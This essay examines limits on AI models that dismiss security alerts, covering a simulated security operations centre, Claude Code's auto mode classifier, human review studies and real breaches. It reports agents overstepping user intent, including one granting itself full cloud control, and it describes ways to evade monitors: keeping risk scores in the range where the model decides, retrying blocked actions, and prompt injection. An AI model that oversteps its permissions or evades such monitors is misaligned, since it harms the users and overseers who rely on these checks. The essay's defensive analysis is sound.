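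A short formula shows what kind of guarantee this is. Let q be the share of detected attacks with at least one alert that the policy doesn't allow the model to close. Let m be the share of the other detected attacks that the model leaves with an open alert. If k now counts attacks instead of single alerts, the share of detected attacks that survive dismissal is

k = q + (1 − q) × m

With an unrestricted model, q is 0 and k falls as far as m does. If q is 0.8, k can't fall below 0.8, even if the model closes every alert it is allowed to.

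### Why the rule has to be outside the model

Writing the rule into the model's instructions would be simpler than enforcing it in program code, but it was less reliable in tests reported in 2026. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* compared the approaches using AI agents that operate physical equipment such as locks. When the agent's instructions stated all seven conditions for a permitted action, 25% of unauthorised requests still succeeded on average. Having a separate model check the conditions lowered the figure to 18%, but two of the six models tried as checkers let through more than 40%, and another refused 40% of legitimate requests. Ordinary program code that tested the same conditions accepted all 3,960 authorised proposals and none of the 5,550 unauthorised ones. The model checkers accepted unauthorised values three to five times as often when they resembled authorised ones as when they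 were clearly different.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives the general reason for preferring code. An attacker can't stop a rule from applying by manipulating the model if the rule is not part of the text that the model interprets. The paper's system also blocks the action if the policy software fails.

But code can test only conditions that somebody can state exactly, and nobody can state exactly what makes an alert harmless. *BlueSTAR* (2026) gives an example of what fixed rules miss. It ran the same attack against the same detectors twice, once with a rule-based responder and once with a language model. The attacker returned after each response, three times in all. The rule-based responder ended the attacker's session every time but never stopped the attacker from moving on to another machine. The language model had a log of its earlier responses,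 concluded that they had not worked, and blocked the third move. A closing policy therefore lets the model judge whether an alert is harmless and fixes only the limits within which that judgement can close the alert.

### Canale's simulated company

Canale tests this arrangement most fully, using a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 internal services running on 166 machines. The company's 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, from logins to database reads. Canale adds 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts, insiders who abuse emergency access, and programs that break out of their restricted environment. The company also has plenty of legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups and urgent repairs. Canale judges each pipeline by the attacks it finds while raising at most ten false positives a day, on the grounds that a security team runs out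 of attention long before computing power.

This is one author's simulation with ideal logging. Every system records its own activity, and every event carries the identifiers that link it to a person, device or service. Attacks are also far more common than in real life, at about 49 a day in the runs that tested complete pipelines. Canale also tested several detection pipelines on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source and lack those links. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the pipelines found the activity of the laboratory's test attackers only once.

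### Following two alerts through the pipeline

Canale's recommended pipeline starts with rules and with statistical baselines that learn what is normal for each person, device and service. Each of these can emit a signal with a score s. The pipeline discounts signals from rules that fire often, giving each a weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where f is the number of times a day that the rule fires. It then updates the risk score r of the person, device or service concerned:

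new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Several weak signals can therefore add up to a high risk r, which halves every six hours if no new signals arrive. Each signal also adds 40% of its weight to closely connected entities, such as the owner of a suspicious laptop, so an attack that crosses several systems raises the risk of several entities. The pipeline raises an alert when r reaches 0.7 and either two different rules contributed or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

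A signal skips this calculation and goes straight to the analysts if it scores 0.9 or more and its rule fires fewer than five times a day. Combined alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more also go straight to the analysts. Gemini 4, a Google model, classifies the remaining alerts as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence score. Only a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 closes an alert.

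The scores in the following two cases are invented, but the formulas and thresholds are Canale's. An engineer opens a production tool at two in the morning, and a rule that fires twice a day produces a signal of 0.6. Minutes later the same engineer uses an unfamiliar application, and a rule that fires five times a day produces a signal of 0.75. Both signals have a weight of 0.5, so the engineer's risk is 0.75 and the alert goes to the model. The model also receives the on-call schedule, which shows that the engineer is on duty tonight. If the model answers "benign" with a confidence of 0.95, the alert closes without a person seeing it, but if its confidence is only 0.8, the alert stays open.

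A second engineer reads a dataset for the first time (0.78, from a rule that fires three times a day) and then takes emergency access although no incident is open (0.85, once a day). The weights are 0.6 and 0.77, the risk is 0.91, and the alert goes straight to the analysts. The model never reads any justification the engineer typed into the emergency-access form, so even an excellent one can't close this alert.

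### Results of the end-to-end test

Canale first ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods. After fixing the configuration, Canale generated three more, which give a fairer test.

| | First three periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Reached analysts whatever the model said | 102 | 105 |
| Depended on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
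| Lost | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False positives a day with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Recall of the whole pipeline | 0.61 | 0.57 |

In both sets, the model cut false positives from well over the budget of ten to well under it. The policy prevented the model from closing the alerts for about 80% of detected attacks, and this share is q in the formula above.

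However, Gemini 4 was not a good filter of individual alerts. In the first three periods, it closed 109 (28%) of the 395 alerts it reviewed that contained evidence of an attack. It missed no attacks because every attack whose alert it closed had another alert that stayed open. That redundancy comes mostly from the way the pipeline spreads risk between connected entities, and a company with less complete logs would have less of it.

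The perfect score in the first three periods may also have been luck. Over all six periods, the model missed four of the 48 attacks that depended on it. At that rate, a run of 25 without a miss would happen about one time in nine. Gemini 4 also doesn't always make the same decision on the same alert. When Canale rescored one attack's only alert, the model closed it, though it had kept it open in the original run.

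The four losses are only 1.6% of the 255 attacks the detectors found. The pipeline's larger weakness is the attacks its detectors miss. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules on the other 16. In the first three periods, the pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the ten held-out types (17%). No policy for closing alerts can help with an attack that never raised one. The few held-out attacks that do raise an alert may also be more likely to be dismissed. In the fresh periods, the model lost two of the 16 detected attacks of held-out types and two of the 112 of familiar types, though these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

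### How much of this is due to the limits?

Canale replayed the same alerts and recorded answers with parts of the design removed. Without the limits on closing, Gemini 4 would have lost four of the 127 attacks detected in the first three periods. The limits added 2.5 false positives a day. A better detector had a much larger effect. In one of the periods, with a simpler detector that scored each entity separately, the same model left 37% of all attacks open for analysts to review. With the connected detector it left 67% open, at the same 3.3 false positives a day. These results therefore give only modest support to the claim that limits matter when the model is good and nobody is trying to mislead it.

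The case for limits is stronger when the model is bad. Canale also replaced Gemini 4 with a small model trained on labelled alerts from the simulation. The small model lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it but could not affect the other 102, so k was still 0.88. An unrestricted Gemini 4 lost 31% of detected attacks in a separate test with the simpler detector, which would put k at 0.69.

The small model also exposed a weakness in the confidence threshold, one of the two limits: the threshold is fixed outside the model, but it is applied to a number the model supplies. All the small model's training examples had used a confidence of 0.9, so it gave that figure for every answer and the threshold never stopped it. Gemini 4's stated confidence is only slightly more informative. Canale measured its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, at 0.18, compared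 with 0.25 for a model that always says 50%. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, after checking that probability against alerts kept out of training, but did not test this.

A high threshold for closing alerts has independent support. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) argues that avoiding wrong verdicts is more important than avoiding uncertain ones, because a model that reliably resolves only some alerts still frees analysts to examine the rest. But the risk threshold is the firmer of Canale's two limits, because the model's self-assessment cannot change it.

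### The limits in auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, closing a flag lets the agent's action run, so a closing policy there lists the actions that the classifier may not approve. Anthropic calls the strictest entries "hard denies". The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to Anthropic's settings guide, the classifier lifts ordinary blocks if the user directly asked for that exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't count as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

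Unlike Canale's policy, hard denies are plain-language instructions to the classifier, a model that can misread them or apply them too loosely. Claude Code has separate permission rules that take effect before the classifier sees the action and are, in Anthropic's words, "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Anthropic tells administrators to use these rules for anything that must never run.

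If a user tells the agent not to publish any changes yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. Anthropic warns in its guide to permission modes that the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. A permission rule would still apply, but it compares the text of a command with a pattern, so it may miss the same action written another way, which a model might have recognized.

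One built-in protection works much like Canale's risk threshold. If the agent issues a standard command to delete the user's home directory or another critical location, and the program recognises it, the program by default sends the request to the user instead of the classifier. In a terminal session, the request is refused if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic also partly protects the policy from tampering. The classifier doesn't read custom auto mode rules from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions. It does read the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent, so text in a project can still influence its decisions.

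Auto mode also returns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Nobody can change these thresholds, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Anthropic describes the rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. A backstop is useful because the classifier missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so an agent that keeps trying may eventually get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal probably receive similar verdicts, so repetition is likely to help an agent less than this.

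The rule counts refusals, and a misled classifier doesn't refuse, so the rule limits repeated attempts but gives no protection against a successful deception. It also needs a person to take over the decision. In the original design, a run with no user present ended at the threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent continues working.

### Do the limits cost too much?

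Every alert that the model may not close takes up an analyst's time. In Canale's first three periods, the limits added about 11 false alerts over the four and a half days that Canale scored, and kept the model from dismissing four attacks. That is about three extra false alerts per attack, which security teams would accept. But the ratio depends on the simulation's unrealistically high number of attacks. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and false alerts just as common, the limits would add about 2,800 false alerts per attack, or more than 230 hours of work at five minutes each.

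The extra work looks much smaller when measured per day. At five minutes an alert, 2.5 more false positives take about 13 minutes, whether or not an attack ever comes. A company of 200 people can spare that time as a precaution. Larger companies face more pressure to let the model close more alerts, because the number of suspicious events grows with the organisation. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the recall of a related pipeline within the same limit of ten false positives a day fell from 0.62 to 0.32.

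### The risk score as a new target

A more serious objection is that fixed limits give an attacker a target. The 80% of attacks that the policy protected came from simulated attackers who did not try to keep their risk below 0.9. If an attacker keeps every alert below 0.9, q is 0 and k equals m, as if there were no policy.

The risk score also measures how unusual an event looks rather than how much damage it can do. Canale's simulation included 39 cases of bulk data copying that left traces in only one log. The recommended pipeline found none of them until Canale added a baseline for the normal volume of reads at each hour of the day. It then found 29.

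Canale's results suggest two replies. First, the exposed range is narrow, because the model decides only on alerts with a risk between 0.7 and 0.9. Below 0.7 the pipeline raises no alert, so an attacker who can stay that low has already evaded the detector and doesn't need to mislead the model. Second, an attack usually raises several alerts, and the attacker has to get all of them closed, including some that contain nothing the attacker wrote. When an automated attacker supplied misleading explanations for seven of the exposed attacks, the pipeline missed none of them, though seven is a small sample.

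Faint attacks can also be detected. Canale planted groups of three weak anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. A simpler version of the risk score detected 70% of the groups, but with about 30 false positives a day, three times the budget. Slower attacks are harder to detect because the score gives evidence less weight as it ages. Extending the score's half-life from one hour to 24 keeps evidence relevant for longer, but it raised false positives from about ten a day to 120. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks instead. None of these experiments tested an attacker who deliberately kept the risk in the range where the model decides, so the objection remains open.

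Another possible answer, suggested by auto mode, is to base the limits on consequences as well as on a score. Auto mode's strictest rules cover kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside or deleting a home directory, however routine the action looks. A security operations centre could likewise forbid its model to close any alert about bulk copying of customer records, even one with a low risk score. Provided that a detector raises the alert, an attacker who wants those records would find it harder to avoid that rule than to look ordinary.

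Someone would still have to think of the right categories in advance. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for the tools that AI agents use, warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. It recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even with auto mode's limits in place.

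## The view that people should keep the decision to close

Under the most cautious view, the model may recommend verdicts but may not close alerts, so whether a real alert stays open depends entirely on the people who read it.

Supporters argue that whether an event is harmless often depends on facts that no log contains. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), imagines a new service that appears on ten servers at once. If the administrators filed a request for the installation, a model can match the service to the request. At a company where staff install software before reporting it, the model has nothing to compare the event with and may one day mistake an attack for routine engineering, whereas an analyst can ask the engineers.

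Missing records cause a related problem. If a server has stopped sending its network log, a model can't tell whether a suspicious program contacted an outside address, but it can still report that it found no sign of an attack. A reader may then take the missing log as evidence that there was no attack. Antipov would let an AI investigate on its own within limits the company sets in advance, but would set even tighter limits on closing an investigation.

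Supporters also want someone to be accountable when an alert is wrongly closed, and they worry about the same error repeating across companies. Suppose the same attack reaches 20 companies, and an analyst at each has an independent 50% chance of missing it. The chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million, and anyone who notices it can warn the rest. But if all 20 companies rely on the same model and it misreads the attack, nobody notices. However, a single correction to a shared model also reaches every company's queue.

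Many practitioners seem to draw the line roughly here. The SANS Institute surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026, and 78% said they actively used AI in their security work, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, says respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities by urgency, but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert was real or judge unusual behaviour. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

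These answers describe trust, which may not match performance. Nobody asked the same people how often a colleague had misdirected them. Bromiley's own rule is to verify an AI's output in proportion to how serious an error would be, which would justify having a human decide on some alerts but not others.

### An AI companion that drafts but cannot close

The best field evidence is in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built an AI agent, the Companion, based on the work they saw there. The Companion retrieves a ticket, searches the logs, looks up outside addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems, so it can't close a ticket. The analyst who closes the ticket files the report and is responsible for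 the decision.

Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They kept all or part of its text on 98. They were less willing to accept its judgement, as the verdicts show. The paper does not state a few of the cells directly, but its counts imply them.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
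|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Local knowledge explains much of the middle row. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule, which flags services that make a private computer reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students at this university routinely set up such connections. None of the Companion's tools contained that information.

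In seven tickets, the Companion labeled the activity malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues found only one clear Companion error among them. In that ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a user's internet address, and the rule fired because some password-stealing programs use the same service. The alert linked to background reading about one such program, and the Companion reported the program as though it was on the computer.

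The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that marked its traffic as malicious. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped the traffic. The Companion classified it as malicious, and the analyst closed the ticket because nothing had got through. Both could be right, since traffic can be hostile and still need no response. But a SOC that records such tickets as "benign" loses the information that someone attempted an attack.

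The table also shows that analysts lowered 34 of the Companion's verdicts, raised two, and overturned none of its 38 benign ones. Those 38 tickets would have ended the same way if the SOC had let the Companion close them by itself. In this deployment, people used their local knowledge to close alerts that the model would have left open. That saves work, but supporters of human closing may be surprised that analysts rescued no real alerts that the model was about to dismiss.

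### Did the analysts check the benign verdicts?

Agreement on all 38 could mean the Companion was right each time, or it could reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking hard for evidence against it. Bono's phishing trial found strong automation bias when analysts saw a false "not malicious" verdict. Banstola and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right for their tickets, because no independent analyst reinvestigated them.

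The researchers did see signs of vigilance. In the Companion's first four weeks, analysts used it on only three tickets. They distrusted results the model typed out, since a model can invent a result that looks exactly like a real one. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the model could not fabricate. In the study's last four weeks, analysts used the Companion on 48% of the SOC's tickets. On one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result, and the analyst caught the invention by asking where the address had come from.

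Screenshots make it easy to confirm the evidence the Companion found, but they are less useful for spotting missing records, because a search it never ran leaves no screenshot. Analysts noticed some gaps anyway, and on 12 tickets they added details about the device, the user or the traffic after the tools had returned nothing. On 26 tickets, however, they deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. They may have had good reason to feel sure, but later readers of the report can't see that the Companion had expressed doubt.

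The conditions also favoured careful checking. Managers let only experienced analysts take part, and these analysts chose which tickets to bring and used an experimental tool at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues expect that trust may change if a SOC officially adopts such a system. Near the end, one analyst was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Drafting saves analysts time, but they can still read only so many tickets. The two quickest of the three main users had median closing times of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes. All three also estimated how much time they saved, which Banstola and colleagues put at 30% to 50%. At 7.6 minutes a ticket, an analyst finishes about 63 in an eight-hour day. The company in the worked example, whose detector raises about 50,000 alerts a day, would still need nearly 800 analysts. The measured times include interruptions, so the true number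 may be lower, but no plausible correction brings it within an ordinary security budget. Requiring a person to decide every closure is therefore realistic only where detectors raise few alerts or something else has already removed many of them.

### Target, 3CX and Capita

Three well-documented breaches show what can happen to a real alert when people make the final decision. Because these are known failures, they don't show how often people get such decisions right.

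The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a fuller timeline of the theft from the American retailer. Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November 2013. On 30 November, the attackers installed software to send out the stolen data, and they updated it twice on the night of 2 December. A separate FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert at each installation. The attackers began extracting data on 2 December. Target's security team did not act on the alerts, and the company learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. The attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards.

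Nobody has publicly established why the team did nothing. The committee's staff suggest that the team could have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alerts often, and the alert did carry only the generic name "malware.binary". But this is conjecture, and their report relies on press articles and outside analyses rather than Target's internal records. The attackers had also made their activity look more innocent by disguising their program as a legitimate product and moving the data during business hours.

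The case of 3CX, which sells software for making phone calls over the internet, is a much clearer record of people judging a real detection false. In March 2023 an update to the company's desktop app contained malicious code hidden by hackers whom the security firm CrowdStrike linked to North Korea. On 22 March a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were seeing warnings about the app from SentinelOne, a malware detection product, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*. Another customer suggested that 3CX ask SentinelOne whether the warning was false. A company representative replied that there were too many antivirus providers to call and left the call to the customer, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*.

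In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, chief executive Nick Galea said the company did not take the warning very seriously because apps of this type often set off antivirus software. Staff submitted the app to VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus engines. None flagged it, "so we just left it at that", he said. In remarks to The Register that appear in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), Galea said a second check a few days later gave the same result. The company changed its mind on 29 March, when CrowdStrike reported the attack. Two days later, NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023) warned that the app was digitally signed and contained hidden malware.

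This case complicates the argument from local knowledge. 3CX's staff knew better than anyone that their app caused false alarms, and that knowledge misled them. They also treated the lack of a VirusTotal detection as proof of safety, which is the mistake that supporters of human closing expect of a model. Anyone else who relied on VirusTotal would have been falsely reassured in the same way, so human judgements can share a blind spot too. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, draws on the breach to argue that AI verdicts need stronger evidence before agents close alerts. The same standard would have helped the people at 3CX. In its account of the lessons it had drawn, the company later promised a formal plan for handling alerts.

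At Capita, a British outsourcing company, the alert was left waiting, though nobody had judged it false. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reconstructs the events. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. At 08:00, Capita's security software raised an alert of the second-highest priority, written in plain English with instructions for the analyst. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour. At 12:21, the attacker was using an administrator's account. The security operations centre (SOC) isolated the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, about 58 hours after the download. By then the attacker had gained access to other parts of the network, and between 29 and 31 March took data on more than 6.6 million people and locked Capita's systems with ransomware.

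Capita often had one analyst on a shift. It said the SOC was handling far more alerts than normal, and high-priority alerts had indeed doubled that month. The ICO replied that in every month since November 2022, including months with far fewer high-priority alerts, the team had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of them. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have contained the attack.

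The Capita case is therefore better evidence for the capacity argument for automation than for any claim about human judgement. A model that only ranked alerts might have brought this one to the analyst's attention sooner, and a system that automatically isolated the computer might not have needed an analyst. The ICO criticised both the shortage of staff and the reliance on manual checks. An alert can stay open for 58 hours without protecting anyone, even if only people may close it.

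The case is also relevant to the wish for someone to answer for mistakes. The ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million, partly for running a SOC that could not respond in time. It held the organisation responsible and did not single out an analyst. A regulator could presumably do the same when a company had allowed a model to close alerts, so accountability doesn't by itself require a person to close each one. A personal signature may still make people check more carefully, as it apparently did among the Companion's users.

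### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared people with auto mode before making it the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. As in Claude Code's original setting, the agent needed the tester's permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

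Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom row suggests that a person would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. At their average rate they would have refused about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

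Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

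Real users' behavior fits these results. Anthropic now puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting a task, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

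Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. The comparison also relies on grading by a model.

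Supporters of human decisions rely on people being responsible for the result, but the testers in the controlled study were not. They worked in an artificial environment on somebody else's project, and approving a bad command would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and had an interest in showing that automatic approval was safe. These objections make 13.6% a doubtful estimate for an engineer working on a live database. They are less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap, because conscientious users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to close it.

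A more basic difference is that the testers had no detector. They saw a stream of mostly harmless requests, whereas a SOC analyst sees events that a system has already flagged as suspicious. The study is good evidence against asking a person to approve everything, but weaker evidence about asking a person to decide only on flagged actions, with the reason for the flag in view. It also doesn't test the argument about repeated errors. If the same dangerous command reached 20 users who each independently had a 13.6% chance of refusing it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them refused. A group of poor reviewers can still raise an alarm, provided that their mistakes are independent and somebody hears about the refusal.

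### When more human review lowers detection

A small mathematical model shows how adding reviewers can make a system worse. In Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, people review a share p of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system acts automatically on the rest. Let r be the detector's recall and h the share of real alerts that a reviewer recognises. Then

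recall of the whole = r × (p × h + (1 − p))

A true alert counts as a successful detection if nobody reviews it, but a reviewer wrongly dismisses it with probability 1 − h. More review therefore lowers recall unless the reviewer is perfect. With r = 0.984 and h = 0.90, raising the reviewed share from 12% to 100% lowers recall from 0.971 to 0.885. It also lowers the share of harmless events that trigger a response from 12.6% to 0.7%.

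That return is large. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. At 12% review, about one in seven automatic or approved responses is aimed at a real attack, compared with nearly three in four at full review. A company whose system kept blocking one harmless event in eight would soon switch it off, so the higher recall may not be available in practice.

The result also assumes that an alert nobody reads still triggers a response. If it waits in a queue instead, the term 1 − p disappears and recall becomes r × p × h.

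| Share of alerts that people review | Recall if the system acts on unread alerts | Recall if unread alerts wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Capita's SOC was mostly in the right-hand column, where more analysts detect more attacks. Auto mode is closer to the middle column, because it automatically blocks an action when the second stage upholds the flag. If users had to confirm every block, tired users would lift some correct ones. The case for human review is therefore strongest where nothing happens if people ignore an alert, and weakest where the system's automatic response is already safe.

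Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Recall and false alarms both change linearly with p, so under any fixed weighting of the two, the best choice is one extreme or the other. An intermediate optimum would need something the model leaves out, such as reviewers who become less accurate as their workload grows, or a way to send them the alerts they can help with most. The paper names both as possible extensions. It also concedes that more review becomes worthwhile if an adversary can exploit the automatic response.

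### Limiting what an agent can reach

In an August 2026 post on his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison accepts Anthropic's main conclusion that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he still declines to rely on it. He points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He worries more about prompt injection than about an agent's accidents. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise an instruction to install a harmful software package, for instance, because it may look like an ordinary step in setting up a project.

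Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if somebody misled the agents. Whether the reviewer is a person or a model then matters less. The expected damage is the number of harmful actions multiplied by the share the reviewer misses and by the average damage each one does. Better review lowers the share missed, but limiting access lowers the average damage even when an adversary has learned how to get approval every time.

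The Companion is a modest example. All its tools are read-only, so an investigation that goes wrong wastes an analyst's time but can't disable an account or close a ticket. The breaches at Target and Capita support the same point. Target's attackers entered with a refrigeration contractor's credentials and reached the payment terminals. To the Senate committee's staff, this suggested that Target had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems. The ICO found that Capita had failed to keep powerful administrator accounts separate from ordinary machines, and treated this as an infringement in its own right. With better separation, ignoring the same alert could have led to less damage at each company.

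Access limits prevent some useful work, because an agent that can't reach the production database can't repair it. Setting them also takes judgement. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to arrange read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control over the company's cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. An agent without the power to grant that role could not have made the mistake, but someone would have had to foresee that the agent didn't need that power.

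## How many real attacks are dismissed when nobody targets the filter

The three views rest partly on different estimates of the share of real alerts that a model closes when nobody is trying to mislead it (1 − k in the earlier formulas). An attacker doesn't have to trick a filter into closing an alert that it would have closed anyway. If the share is around 2%, a team has a lot to lose from an attacker who learns how the filter works, but if it is around 40%, even an attacker who knows nothing about the filter will often get past it.

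### A contest to silence false heart alarms

Before language models could filter alarms, hospital engineers measured how many real ones their filters dismissed. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a public contest, the PhysioNet challenge, for programs that suppress false alarms in intensive care. The organisers collected 1,250 recordings from bedside monitors in four hospitals, each leading up to an alarm for one of five life-threatening heart rhythms, and kept 500 secret for scoring. Experts labelled the alarms true or false, and the organisers left out recordings on which too few experts agreed.

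The monitor was the detector, and the competitor's program was the dismissal stage. The organisers supplied a simple example program that calculates the heart rate from the patient's blood pressure or pulse signal, if that signal is clean enough, and suppresses the alarm if the heart rate contradicts it. For instance, an alarm for a stopped heart is probably false if the blood pressure shows a strong, regular pulse.

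The organisers scored each program by

score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the false alarms suppressed, FP the false alarms let through and FN the true alarms suppressed. A suppressed true alarm weighs five times as much in the denominator as a false alarm let through.

In practice the penalty is slightly milder. Letting a false alarm through lowers the numerator by one, while suppressing a true alarm lowers the numerator by one and raises the denominator by four. For a program with a score of S, suppressing a true alarm therefore lowers the score 1 + 4S times as much as letting a false one through, or about 4.3 times as much at a score of 0.81. To maximise its score, that program should suppress any alarm with less than about a 19% chance of being real, though a doctor might want a much lower threshold for alarms that signal a stopped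 heart.

The best program that had to decide at once scored 81.39 out of 100, and the best that could use up to 30 more seconds of data scored 85.04. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winners suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones without the extra data, and 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones with it. Both pairs of figures fit the scores if about 30% of the test alarms were true. The extra data cut wrongful suppressions by a factor of eight, but 20% of false alarms got through instead of 12%.

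An average loss of true alarms can also hide a higher loss for one kind of alarm. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* cites an earlier algorithm that suppressed 59.7% of false alarms. It suppressed no true alarms of most kinds, but it suppressed 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia.

### Weak signs of consent in auto mode

Auto mode makes a similar tradeoff using a language model. The first two rows of the table give Anthropic's published error rates, and the last row follows from them.

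| | Harmless actions (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions (52 real cases) | Data thefts (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the first stage alone | 8.5% flagged | 6.6% missed | 1.8% missed |
| Error of both stages together | 0.4% flagged | 17% missed | 5.7% missed |
| Share of first-stage flags that the second stage closes | 95% | 11% | 4% |

Most of the system's misses occur because the second stage closes a real flag. The system misses 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and these closed flags account for 10.4 of those 17 percentage points. It misses 5.7% of data thefts, and closed flags account for 3.9 of those 5.7 points.

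The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to recognise. The artificial thefts may be easier to recognise, because sending secrets to an outside address looks wrong whatever the user asked for.

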